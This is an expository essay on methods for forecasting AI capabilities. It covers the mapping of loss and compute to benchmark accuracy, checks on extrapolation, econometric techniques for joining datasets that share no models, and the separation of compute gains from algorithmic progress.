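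Accuracy is harder to predict than loss, and *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) explains why for multiple-choice tests. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.10 and the three wrong ones 0.08, 0.01 and 0.01, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives the correct option 0.20 and the wrong ones 0.25, 0.03 and 0.02. The loss on the correct option, −ln p, has improved from 2.30 to 1.61. But accuracy depends only on how the options compare with each other, and the correct option's share of their total probability has dropped from 50% to 40%. The larger model gives a wrong option the highest probability, so it misses a question that the small model gets right.

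Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result on each question followed training compute in five model families. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log-probability of the correct answer. That share fell to 40% when they counted only the probability on the available options, and further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

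Averaging over many questions removes some of this noise. But a mapping from loss to accuracy still depends on how much probability models assign to the wrong options, which the loss on the correct option does not measure. If large models assign a different share of the probability to the wrong options than small models do, the mapping will be inaccurate for the large models, however well it fits the small ones.

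### How often the curve has a usable shape

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks for which an earlier study had recorded both loss and accuracy. Accuracy followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss on 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, accuracy fell as the loss improved, changed direction, was too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, or rose suddenly after a flat stretch.

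Lourie and colleagues got the 39% by classifying the shapes of whole curves. They didn't hide the largest models and try to predict them, so the figure is not a success rate for forecasts. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, cite the study as showing that most such fits fail to extrapolate, but it didn't test extrapolation. A task with a sudden rise might be quite predictable once a few models are past the start of the rise, and a task whose results closely follow a line might still bend further on.

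The study is more directly useful on what can change the shape of the mapping. It compares ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, one group's results showed no trend, but only because its models covered a narrow range of losses. The trend was visible in the other group's results, which covered a wider range. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy went up and down for one group's models but followed a clean curve for the other's. The groups' setups differed in several ways, including the number of answer options.

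Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. Models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, two collections of web text, followed the same curve relating loss to score on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, when loss was measured on C4. With loss measured on computer code instead, the C4 models looked much better at a given loss. A forecaster who combines loss figures from different developers could easily mistake such a difference for a feature of the mapping.

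Finnveden assumed in 2020 that models that predict text equally well would do equally well on tasks. Later work supports this for models trained on the same data. The small models a developer trains for a forecast usually meet that condition, but models released by different companies or in different years usually don't.

### Going straight from compute to accuracy

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, asked whether the intermediate measure was worth having. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, all with the same recipe, and fitted accuracy Q directly to training compute C:

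−ln Q = A / C^α

The constants A and α differ between benchmarks. Suppose accuracy, Q, is 50% at some compute budget and α is 0.2. Then −ln Q is 0.69. Ten times the compute divides this by 10^0.2, or 1.58, which gives 0.44 and an accuracy of 65%. Another factor of ten raises accuracy to 76%. For multiple-choice tests, accuracy was first rescaled so that guessing scored 0.

They fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on models with up to 6.7 times as much. They did the same with a more flexible direct curve that allows one bend, and with two versions of the two-stage method.

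| Method | R² on the fitted models | Average error on the larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, simple formula | 0.986 | 1.5 points |
| Direct, with one bend | 0.993 | 2.0 points |
| Two-stage, straight-line mapping | 0.943 | 4.4 points |
| Two-stage, logistic mapping | 0.974 | 4.7 points |

The curve with a bend fitted the smaller models best but predicted the larger ones less well than the simple formula. Similarly, among the two-stage methods, the logistic mapping had the higher R² but a slightly larger error. In a separate comparison over twelve benchmarks, the simple formula and the curve with a bend each did better on six, so the results don't support always using one shape.

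Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-stage method's larger errors to mistakes in the predicted loss, which carry over into the predicted accuracy, where the mapping adds its own error. This is plausible, but some of the extra error may also come from overfitting, since the simple formula fits two constants and the logistic mapping fits four, on top of those needed to predict the loss.

The result also seems to conflict with that of Pimpale and colleagues, who found that a second stage helped in three of four combinations. This is probably because the Apple models shared a recipe and their compute was known exactly, so an intermediate measure could add little. Public models also differ in data and methods, which compute doesn't capture. The Apple results suggest that the choice of training data can matter a lot. When the team trained models only on C4, their performance on code and mathematics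 stayed at chance, so a curve from the main experiment would have been useless for predicting it.

They also left out runs that scored within 5 points of random guessing, because those scores were too noisy to fit. They found that extrapolation became reliable only beyond a certain amount of compute, which varied by benchmark.

### An 18-fold extrapolation

Patel and colleagues tested a longer extrapolation with a different kind of proxy. They gave a model a worked solution, one token at a time, and recorded how well it predicted each next token. One measure counts how often the solution's next token is among the model's top five predictions. Another gives more weight to rare tokens. A model can do fairly well on such measures before it can solve the problem, so they are informative even while benchmark scores are close to chance. Patel and colleagues defined 80 measures and, for each benchmark,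 chose the one that extrapolated best within the early part of training.

The test used a single training run, that of the open model OLMo-3-7B. Curves fitted to versions of the model saved during the first 80,000 training steps were used to predict its accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as much compute. The average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points for the new measures, 5.9 for ordinary loss and 5.5 for the number of steps. On HellaSwag, all three had an R² above 0.9 in the early data, but their errors at the end of training were 0.3, 9.4 and 10.5 points respectively.

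The results vary a lot across benchmarks, which the averages don't show. The new measures were best on only five of the ten. On OpenBookQA, a science test, they missed by 6.9 points, while the step-based curve was almost exactly right. On ARC Easy, they missed by 4.9 points, while ordinary loss missed by 0.1. The paper describes its method as comparable to the best alternative even where it did worse, which is hard to accept for these two benchmarks.

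A bigger problem is that, for the new measures and for loss, the paper appears to have taken the proxy's value from the finished model instead of forecasting it. If so, it tested only the mapping, not the full two-stage forecast. The number of steps is known in advance, so the step-based curve was the only one of the three that gave a complete forecast. A separate experiment did extrapolate the new measures over about a fourfold increase in compute, with an average error of 3% of each measure's range, but it used six harder benchmarks, so the two results can't simply be combined.

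The model's size and architecture also stayed the same throughout. This makes the result relevant to a developer deciding whether to continue a run, but weaker evidence about a mapping that has to work for a model of another design. Patel and colleagues say it is an open question whether the pattern holds across model sizes.

### Whether the mapping holds for later models

A mapping can also fail because the models change, even when the forecast stays within the old range of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on thousands of publicly available models. Many were versions of the same base model with additional training to follow instructions or solve particular kinds of problem. For each amount of compute used to train the base model, the paper estimated the score that 98% of models would fall below,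 using an S-curve with both its floor and its ceiling estimated from the data.

They divided the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. But only 2% of models should be above the curve, so a 2-point shortfall would double that share. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a constant that ignored compute.

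Competition mathematics was the main exception, where too many of the later models scored above the curve. The paper estimates that the score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in the data. A ceiling fitted to the early scores could therefore have reflected the training methods of the time rather than a limit of the benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues ran the tests between periods only on the range of compute that both periods covered, to avoid extrapolating. Their results are good evidence that some mappings from compute to score last for a few months, but not evidence about whether the S-curve remains accurate at larger amounts of compute.

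### Checks before extrapolating

A forecaster can test extrapolation by removing the models with the highest proxy values, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the ones left out. A random test set, like the one Ho and colleagues used, doesn't test this. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted curves for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, used models with 67 to 134 million for validation, and kept the 268-million size for the final test. The separate validation set matters because a forecaster who tries several curves and keeps the one that best predicts the test models no longer has an independent test.

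They also found that small models can mislead because their results depend more on training settings such as the learning rate. They saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, and got an accurate one only when they tried 256. Poor tuning raises the loss more for small models than for large ones, so it can make the loss appear to fall faster with size than it really does.

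The held-out stretch should be about as long as the forecast. If training compute doubles every nine months, the factor of 6.7 in the Apple test corresponds to about two years of growth and the factor of 18 in the OLMo test to about three. Finnveden's milestones were between three and six orders of magnitude away. A successful test over a factor of 7 or 18 is little evidence of how a curve behaves over a factor of a million.

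**Fit rival shapes and report the spread.** Suppose a benchmark score is 20% at one compute budget and 40% at ten times that budget. The four curves below pass through both points exactly:

| Curve | 10 times more compute | 100 times more | 1,000 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
| Logistic, ceiling 80% | 60% | 72% | 77% |
| −ln Q = A / C^α | 59% | 74% | 84% |
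| Straight line in log compute | 60% | 80% | 100% |

The choice of curve changes the first forecast by at most 5 points, but this spread grows to 11 points at 100 times the compute and 23 points at 1,000 times. Readers cannot see this growth if the forecaster publishes only one row.

The uncertainty about shape is at least as large as this spread, because the true curve may have none of these shapes. The forecaster can drop a shape if it predicts the held-out models poorly or conflicts with something already known, such as a ceiling estimated by checking the questions. A slightly lower R² is a poor reason to drop one, as the Apple comparison shows.

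**A proxy is preferable if its forecast value lies inside the fitted range.** This is often impossible for the best model of a future year, since its score will be higher than any on record. It is easier for a developer behind the frontier. Suppose a company's best model is 10 ECI points below the frontier and improves by 14 points a year. For about eight and a half months, its forecast scores will be within the range that frontier models have already reached. If those models' time horizons have been measured, the forecast only requires interpolation, and the curve's shape beyond the frontier doesn't matter.

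Sometimes the forecaster can widen the fitted range instead of extrapolating beyond it. The BoolQ trend appeared when the data covered more values of loss, and a developer can add such values with little extra compute by testing earlier versions of a model saved during training. This works only if the relationship between loss and accuracy is the same for those versions as for finished models, which the forecaster can check where their losses overlap.

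Compute is a riskier proxy for a developer that is behind its competitors. Its next model may use as much compute as others used two years ago, but the same compute now produces a more capable model, so a mapping fitted to the older models would predict too low a score.

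## Joining two series that share no cases

Few of the newest AI models have both a known training compute and a measured time horizon. At the extreme, the two samples share no cases, so one gives only the distribution of X and the other only the distribution of Y.

Econometricians call this problem data combination. Studies of income mobility often have parents' incomes in one data set and children's in another, with no way to link parents to their children. Research on consumption has the same difficulty when one survey covers income and another covers spending. Ridder and Moffitt (2007) survey the methods for such cases in *The Econometrics of Data Combination*. They write that what a researcher can learn depends on the kind of samples, the goal of the analysis and the assumptions the researcher is willing to make.

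### What two separate distributions allow

Suppose three models have X values of 10, 20 and 30 and time horizons of 8, 32 and 128 minutes, but we don't know which horizon goes with which X value. There are six ways to pair them. For each pairing, we can fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against X and extend it to X = 40.

| Horizons paired with X = 10, 20, 30 | Slope (doublings per point) | Forecast at X = 40 |
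|---|---|---|
| 8, 32, 128 | 0.2 | 512 minutes |
| 8, 128, 32 | 0.1 | 128 minutes |
| 32, 8, 128 | 0.1 | 128 minutes |
| 32, 128, 8 | −0.1 | 8 minutes |
| 128, 8, 32 | −0.1 | 8 minutes |
| 128, 32, 8 | −0.2 | 2 minutes |

The two lists are equally compatible with every row. Even with a thousand models, we would know both distributions very well but not how to pair the entries in the two lists.

The data do limit how steep the line can be. If s(X) and s(Y) are the standard deviations and r is the unknown correlation, the slope of the best-fitting line is r × s(Y)/s(X). A correlation lies between −1 and 1, so the slope lies between −s(Y)/s(X) and +s(Y)/s(X). Here s(X) is 10 points and s(Y) is 2 doublings, so the limits are −0.2 and 0.2, the slopes in the last and first rows. The range always includes zero, because separate lists of X and Y can never rule out that the two are unrelated.

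Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls the set of values that fit both the data and the stated assumptions the sharp identification region. An outer region contains all of those values and may also include some that don't fit. Outer regions are easier to compute and often sufficient. Molinari cites work by Hoeffding in 1940 and Fréchet in 1951 on the limits that two separate distributions place on their joint distribution.

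The interval from the standard deviations can be wider than necessary. *Partially Linear Models under Data Combination* (D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel, 2022) derives the sharp interval, the narrowest that the data allow, under the assumption that the average of Y is a linear function of X. Suppose the top tenth of models by compute average 1.5 powers of ten above the mean, and the top tenth by horizon average 3 doublings above the mean. If the slope were 2.5, the top tenth by compute would have horizons averaging 3.75 doublings above the mean. But no tenth of the models can have a higher average horizon than the top tenth by horizon, so the slope can be at most 3/1.5 = 2. The same comparison works for the top 1%, the top half or any other share, and the smallest ratio is the upper limit on the slope. If both variables are normally distributed, all these ratios equal s(Y)/s(X), and the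 interval from the standard deviations is already sharp.

The difference can be large. In one of the paper's examples, Y is normal with variance 1, and X has a heavier-tailed Laplace distribution with variance 2. The standard deviations allow slopes from −0.707 to 0.707, but the sharp region contains only 0, because any other slope would make extreme values of Y more common than a normal distribution allows.

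This result is of limited use to forecasters because it requires the line to stay straight for arbitrarily large X. In *Linear Regressions with Combined Data*, D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel (2025) drop that requirement and consider only the best-fitting line, whatever the shape of the true relation. The steepest possible line then comes from pairing the largest X with the largest Y, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. In the same example, their formula gives a limit of about 0.69, hardly different from 0.707. With a few dozen models and no guarantee of a straight relation, the simple limit is usually good enough.

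### Using date as the link

The usual solution is to find a variable that both samples contain. Because ballots are secret, for example, researchers who want to relate votes to income compare counties' vote shares with their average incomes, using the county as the link. For AI models, the obvious link is the release date. Forecasters can fit each series against release date and use the ratio of the two slopes as the slope of the mapping.

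If training compute grows by a factor of about 4.5 a year (0.65 powers of ten) and the time horizon doubles every seven months (1.71 times a year), the ratio of slopes is 1.71/0.65 = 2.63 doublings for each tenfold increase in compute.

This is an instrumental-variable estimate with date as the instrument. An instrument is a variable that is related to X and has no connection with Y except through X. Write t for the date and u for everything besides X that affects Y:

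Y = α + βX + u

If u is uncorrelated with t, then cov(t, Y) = β × cov(t, X), and so

β = cov(t, Y) / cov(t, X)

The numerator uses only dates and horizons, and the denominator uses only dates and compute, so the two can be estimated from different samples. Dividing each covariance by the variance of t gives the slope of a trend line, so β is the ratio of the two slopes.

*The Effect of Age at School Entry on Educational Attainment* (Angrist and Krueger, 1990; journal version 1992) used this two-sample form. No large data set recorded both the age at which people started school and how much education they eventually got, but for one cohort of students, the 1960 Census showed age at entry and the 1980 Census recorded education. Both censuses also contained each person's quarter of birth, which served as the instrument. The results suggested that compulsory schooling laws forced roughly 10%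 of students to stay in school. *Data Integration in Causal Inference* (Shi, Pan and Miao, 2021) describes how geneticists now do something similar with gene variants as instruments.

Trend slopes are safer than covariances if the two series cover different spans. Suppose the slopes are 0.65 for compute and 1.71 for horizon, and the variance of the dates is 4 in the compute sample and 1 in the horizon sample. The covariances are then 0.65 × 4 = 2.6 and 1.71 × 1 = 1.71, so their ratio is 0.66, while the ratio of slopes is 2.63. A two-stage version avoids this error. It fits X to the date in one sample, uses that fit to predict X in the other, and regresses Y on the predicted values. If the trends are straight lines and date is the only instrument, the result is exactly the ratio of slopes.

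**Date must affect the target only through the proxy.** This assumption is much harder to defend for release dates than for birthdays, because many things besides compute change from year to year. The ratio attributes all of their effects to compute. If other causes raise the horizon by δ doublings a year, the ratio equals β + δ/0.65 instead of the true slope β. A true slope of 1.5 with 0.735 doublings a year from other causes would also produce a ratio of 2.63. Such causes are likely in AI because better algorithms lengthen the horizon at any given level of compute.

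The 2025 paper by D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues shows how much can depend on this condition. It first examines racial disparities in patent approval, where the approval data contain applicants' last names but not their race. Researchers can use names to link approvals to data on race, but patent examiners also see the names, so names might affect approval directly. When the paper allowed for a direct effect, the range of possible disparities was generally wide. In a second application, on patience, risk-taking and educational performance across countries, the ranges were narrower, and some excluded the estimate from using the link in the usual way.

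**Both samples must describe the same population.** At any given date, the models with known compute should resemble the models with measured horizons. If the models in the horizon series are always a year ahead of those in the compute series, the ratio is still 2.63, but pairing the two trend lines by date gives every compute value a horizon 3.3 times too long. If the lead grows over time, the ratio is also wrong.

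A difference between the two samples' release dates is less serious. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues show how to reweight the samples when the linking variable is distributed differently in each, as long as cases with the same value of the linking variable are comparable. A forecaster could check this by comparing other characteristics that both samples record, such as the developer or whether the model's weights are public. Information that only one sample contains cannot narrow the range of possible slopes, so adding parameter counts to the compute data, for example, doesn't help unless the horizon data have them too.

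**If the periods don't overlap either, the ratio is reliable only if both trends continued unchanged.** Suppose the compute series covers 2015 to 2022 and the horizon series covers 2023 to 2026. The ratio then divides the horizon slope from the later period by the compute slope from the earlier one. If compute growth slowed after 2022 to 0.40 powers of ten a year (the nine-month doubling time that Pimpale and colleagues cite), the ratio for the later period would be 4.3 instead of 2.6, and the error would not be visible in either series.

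### What the ratio adds to a one-step forecast

If compute continues on its trend, the ratio of slopes adds nothing to the forecast. The trend stage predicts growth of 0.65 powers of ten a year, and the mapping multiplies this by 1.71/0.65, which gives 1.71 doublings a year, the same as the horizon's own trend. Any error in the measured growth of compute also cancels out.

The two forecasts differ only when the forecaster expects compute to leave its trend, as when forecasting the effect of a compute slowdown on AI. If compute growth halves to 0.325 powers of ten a year, the ratio gives 0.855 doublings of the horizon a year. Over three years, the horizon would become 5.9 times as long, compared with 35 times on the old trend.

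The ratio changes the forecast only when compute growth changes, and it is least reliable then because date may also affect the horizon through other causes. If the true slope were 1.5 and other causes added 0.735 doublings a year, the old trend would have looked the same, but halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth only to 1.22 doublings a year. The horizon would become 12.7 times as long in three years, more than twice what the ratio predicts.

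### Refuting a mapping with separate data

Models released in the same year differ in compute and in time horizon, and the size of those differences can be used to test a proposed slope between the two. When both samples contain a common variable, such as release year, D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues group the cases by it, subtract each group's average from X and Y, and apply the limits on the slope to what remains. If the slope is the same in every group, it must fall within every group's limit, so the strictest limit applies.

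Suppose that within a year, compute has a standard deviation of 0.5 powers of ten and the horizon has a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings. The slope can then be at most 1.5/0.5 = 3, so a slope of 2.63 is possible. If the horizon's standard deviation is only 1.0, the limit is 2, and the data refute the mapping. With a slope of 2.63, differences in compute alone would give the horizon a standard deviation of 2.63 × 0.5 ≈ 1.3 doublings, which is more than the actual 1.0.

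With a slope of at most 2, compute growth of 0.65 powers of ten a year accounts for at most 1.3 of the 1.71 doublings a year. At least 0.41 doublings a year must come from something else that changes with time.

Separate data can refute a mapping but can't confirm one, because very different slopes can pass the same test. When the limit is 3, a slope of 2.63 passes, but so do slopes of 1.5, 0 and −1.

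Even a refutation is uncertain when the samples are small. With ten models in each sample and roughly normal values, the limit has a standard error of about a third of its size. A limit of 2 then has a standard error of about 0.67, so 2.63 is less than one standard error away. Separating the two by two standard errors would take about 40 models in each sample.

Measurement error can also make the test reject a correct mapping. Outsiders have to estimate undisclosed compute, and their errors make the spread of X look larger than it is. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.33 powers of ten, about a factor of two, then a measured spread of 0.5 corresponds to a true spread of 0.375. With a horizon spread of 1.0, the limit rises from 2 to 2.7, and the test no longer rejects the mapping. Errors in the horizons have the opposite effect and make the test too lenient.

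Selection is probably the more common problem. If the horizon sample contains only the strongest models of each year while the compute sample contains models of all kinds, the horizons will look too similar and the limit will be too low. The error arises because the two samples describe different populations, so it is not evidence about the mapping.

Even after a genuine refutation, 2.63 could be the effect of giving a developer ten times as much compute. Developers with less compute may have compensated with better methods, which would make horizons more similar than compute alone implies. But the ratio would still be a bad mapping, because it would exaggerate the difference in horizon between two models of the same year.

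### Other ways to link the samples

**Statistical matching** uses the same kind of data. For each case in one sample, the analyst finds a case in the other with the same value of the shared variable and copies the missing measurement from it. For example, the analyst would assign a 2025 model with known compute the horizon of another 2025 model. The result looks like an ordinary data set with shared cases.

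Shi and colleagues explain that joining X and Y through a shared variable is valid only if X and Y are independent among cases with the same value of that variable. If the shared variable is date, the analyst must assume that models with more compute don't tend to have longer horizons than other models from the same year, which is hard to believe. The assumption would be more plausible if the analyst could also match on characteristics such as developer and price, because the matched models would then differ in fewer ways.

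When we use the ratio of slopes, we assume that date has no effect once we know a model's compute. Matching requires the opposite assumption, that compute is uninformative once we know the date. If compute growth halves, the ratio predicts 0.855 doublings a year, while matching still predicts 1.71.

A forecaster can easily miss this, because a matched data set still shows a strong relation between compute and horizon. With seven equally sized yearly groups and a within-year compute spread of 0.5, a line through the matched data would have a slope of about 2.3. The slope arises entirely because both quantities rise over time. Using this line to predict the effect of a compute slowdown contradicts the assumption used to create the matched data.

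**A surrogate index** links two samples through short-term outcomes, called surrogates, that appear in both. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) developed it in *The Surrogate Index* for experiments whose final results take years to arrive. The first sample also contains the treatment, and the second also contains the long-term outcome. The index is the expected long-term outcome given the surrogates, estimated from the second sample. The treatment's effect on the index is the estimate of its effect on the long-term outcome.

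A linear model predicts the effect on the outcome by multiplying the effect on each proxy by that proxy's coefficient and adding the results. Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In other data, each extra point in mathematics goes with a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the share of students who finish school, and each extra point in reading with a rise of 1 percentage point. The predicted effect of smaller classes on the share who finish school is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

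The method requires three assumptions. Treatment assignment must be as good as random, at least among people with the same background characteristics. Surrogacy requires the treatment and the long-term outcome to be independent once we know the surrogates. Comparability requires the relation between surrogates and outcome to be the same in both samples. It also requires the second sample to cover all the surrogate values found in the first, which rules out using the relation beyond its fitted range.

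Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment at four sites in California. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and the treatment assignments for the other three, then tried to recover Riverside's long-term effect. The estimate from an index based on the first six quarters was close to the effect measured over nine years. For employment, its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate. This is encouraging, but the other three sites ran the same programme, so the samples were more plausibly comparable than two unrelated samples would be.

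For AI, a capability score such as the ECI could serve as the surrogate. Some models have a known training compute and a score, while others have a score and a time horizon. The mapping of Ho and colleagues implies that the time horizon doubles with every 4.5 ECI points. If ten times as much compute raises the ECI by 10 points among models of the same date, each tenfold increase in compute gives about 2.2 doublings of the time horizon. Unlike the ratio of slopes, this calculation doesn't attribute all progress over time to compute.

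The mapping assumes that two models with the same score have the same expected horizon, however much compute each one used. This would fail if extra compute helped models with long tasks in ways that benchmarks don't measure, or if some developers trained their models specifically for the benchmarks. Athey and colleagues discuss a similar problem with clickbait. Clicks on informative advertisements predict purchases, but a clickbait advertisement produces clicks without increasing interest in the product. Adding time spent on the website as a second surrogate would probably reduce the error, and a forecaster could likewise use several kinds of benchmark instead of one overall score.

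When no sample contains both the treatment and the outcome, researchers cannot test surrogacy. Athey and colleagues therefore propose building a library of indices that have matched known long-term results in several studies. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to check the predicted horizon against the measured one whenever METR measures a model whose compute is public.

### What a few shared cases would buy

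Molinari recommends starting with what the data imply on their own, then adding assumptions and reporting how each changes the range of possible answers. The table applies this approach to the example with within-year spreads of 0.5 and 1.5. Every row depends on the assumption of a straight line with the same slope each year. The last column also depends on the assumptions that this slope is the effect of compute and that other causes of progress continue at the same pace.

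| Added assumption | Doublings per tenfold compute, within a year | Doublings a year if compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3 to 3 | 0.7 to 2.7 |
| More compute never shortens the horizon | 0 to 3 | 0.7 to 1.7 |
| The same, and compute explains at least a quarter of the within-year variance in horizons | 1.5 to 3 | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Date matters only through compute | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Compute is uninformative once we know the date | 0 | 1.7 |

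The third row shows one use of shared cases. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues suggest using a validation sample, a separate group of cases with all the measurements, to set a minimum for how much of the target the explanatory variables explain. If compute explains at least a quarter of the variance, the correlation is at least 0.5 in size, and the slope is at least 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. This halves the second row's ranges for the slope and for growth after a slowdown.

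Shared cases also allow a direct estimate of the slope. With ten models chosen at random from one year, the standard error would be about 0.5 if the true slope is 2.63 and about 0.9 if it is 0. That is usually precise enough to tell which of the last two rows is closer to the truth, but not to distinguish a slope of 2.6 from a slope of 2.

Choosing models carefully reduces the number that must be measured. Four models from the same year, two with about 5.6 times the average compute and two with about 5.6 times less, would determine the slope as precisely as nine chosen at random. But four points are too few to show how widely models scatter around the line, so the forecaster would need an estimate of the scatter from another source.

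Missing time horizons are easier to fill in than missing compute figures, because an evaluator can still test an old model if its weights are public, but nobody outside the company can measure the compute used in a secret training run. A slope fitted to the added data would describe models with public weights and disclosed compute. To apply it to the frontier, forecasters would still have to assume that a tenfold increase in compute lengthens time horizons as much at companies that keep their compute secret.

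## Separating compute from algorithmic progress

Even if every developer published its training compute and every model had a capability score, we might still not know how much of the improvement in capability came from compute, because methods also improved as compute grew.

Write C for the capability score, F for training compute and t for time in years. A simple mapping that includes both causes is

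C = k ln F + b t + constant

Here b is the yearly gain from better methods at a fixed amount of compute, and k is the gain from each unit of ln F. Multiplying compute by ten adds 2.3k.

Suppose compute grows steadily, so that ln F rises by g each year. Substituting this into the mapping gives

C = (kg + b) t + constant

A time series of frontier scores therefore determines only the sum kg + b. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, g is ln 4.5, or 1.50. A trend of 0.56 units a year is then equally consistent with k = 0.20 and b = 0.26, with k = 0 and b = 0.56, and with k = 0.37 and b = 0.

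As with the ratio of slopes, the split doesn't affect a forecast in which both trends continue, since every pair adds 1.68 units in three years. It matters once compute growth slows, because a fall in the growth rate of ln F from g to g′ reduces annual progress by k(g − g′). Halving g would halve annual progress if k is 0.37 and would have no effect if k is 0.

In practice some models use more compute than the trend for their date and some use less, and these deviations carry all the information about k. With n models, the standard error of k is about

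σ / (s√n)

where s is the standard deviation of ln F around its trend and σ is the scatter in scores that the mapping doesn't explain. Take 13 frontier models, with σ = 0.1 and compute typically within a factor of 1.5 of the trend (s = 0.4). The standard error is 0.07, so an estimate of 0.16 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.30. If compute typically differed from the trend by a factor of ten, the standard error would be only 0.012. Adding small models to the sample is therefore tempting, but their methods may differ from those of frontier models.

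### Comparing models trained with one recipe

Ho and colleagues dealt with this by estimating k within model families. A developer trains the members of a family with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute, so b cancels when they are compared. They had enough data to do this for three generations of LLaMA, Meta's openly released models, with four models in each.

They then subtracted k ln F from the scores of frontier models and measured b as the yearly rise in the remainder. As methods improve, C stays constant only if k ln F falls by b each year, so the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of exp(b/k) each year.

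| Family used for k | k | b (95% interval) | Yearly fall in compute needed | kg + b if compute grows 4.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 5-fold (2 to 10) | 0.57 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 4-fold (1 to 10) | 0.56 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 20-fold (7 to 50) | 0.58 |

The averages, k = 0.168 and b = 0.297, give a fall of about 6-fold a year, with a range of 1- to 50-fold across the families. The range is so wide because a lower k raises the estimate in two ways. It increases b, which is the part of the trend that k doesn't explain, and b is then divided by the lower k. The sums in the last column hardly differ, but this doesn't support any of the three splits because b is calculated as the remainder.

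Ho and colleagues don't know why LLaMA 3.1 gives such a low k. They trust this estimate less than the other two but had no strong reason to drop it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* points out that Meta trained every size of LLaMA 3.1 on the same text, so extra compute went only into making the model larger. Frontier developers have probably increased model size and training text together, which may not have the same effect.

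That paper also estimated the effect of compute within model families, using LLaMA 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but with time horizon as the outcome. It found that a 1% increase in compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45%. Under the mapping of Ho and colleagues, where the logarithm of the horizon rises by 3.69 for each unit of capability, this gives k = 0.12. Yet the paper's estimate of algorithmic progress is only 3.5-fold a year, with an interval of about 2 to 37, mainly because it used the slower growth of horizons since 2019 and so attributed less growth to better methods. Two analyses can therefore have the same k but different estimates of algorithmic progress because they measured the overall trend over different periods.

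### Pooling all models

Three families of four models are a small sample for estimating k. Ho and colleagues also fitted one line to every model with a compute estimate, ignoring release dates. This gave k = 0.22 (interval 0.19 to 0.24), with compute needs at the capability frontier falling 2.7-fold a year. When they instead tracked the models with the best methods for their date, compute needs fell 3.5-fold a year.

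The pooled k is biased upwards, as they acknowledge. Later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a line that ignores dates credits compute with part of what the methods did. In large samples the fitted slope is

k + b × cov(t, ln F) / var(ln F)

If every model lay exactly on the compute trend, this would equal k + b/g, or 0.37 with the family averages. The actual figure is much lower, presumably because many recent models are small, which weakens the link between date and compute. The narrow interval around 0.22 reflects only sampling error and does not account for this bias.

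Adding the release date to the regression seems like the obvious fix. When Ho and colleagues did so, they estimated that b was 0.37 and that compute needs fell 20-fold a year, with an interval of 7 to 40. These figures imply a k of about 0.12. Including the date thus raises estimated algorithmic progress from about 3-fold to 20-fold a year.

### Developers choose their compute

Including the date doesn't remove all of the bias, because developers of the same year differ in the quality of their methods and can take this into account when they decide how much compute to use. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out the consequences. Let u be a model's deviation from the trend in ln F, and let e be how much better its methods are than the average for its date, measured as the equivalent increase in ln F. In the notation used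 here, a regression on compute and date gives

estimated k = k × (1 + cov(u, e) / var(u))

The estimate of b moves in the opposite direction, so kg + b stays correct. The regression can therefore fit the trend perfectly and still get the split between compute and algorithmic progress badly wrong. The table shows this for true values of k = 0.20 and b = 0.26.

| Methods of models with extra compute | cov(u, e) / var(u) | Estimated k | Estimated b | Implied yearly fall in compute needed |
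|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 3.7-fold |
| Better than average | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 1.4-fold |
| Worse than average | −0.5 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 61-fold |

For a given covariance, the bias grows as compute follows its trend more closely, because var(u) shrinks. Collinearity therefore makes the estimate both less precise and more sensitive to selection.

The bias could go in either direction. Companies with the most data and compute may also have the best engineers, which would make the covariance positive. But a company with better methods may lead the market with a modest training run and see no reason to pay for a larger one.

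Whitfill offers one piece of evidence, which suggests that algorithmic progress has been overestimated. In controlled experiments, the exponent relating loss to the amount of training data is about 0.37, but *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated it at about 0.04 from published models. If selection explained the whole gap, the paper's estimated rate of progress would be about nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two estimates could differ for many other reasons.

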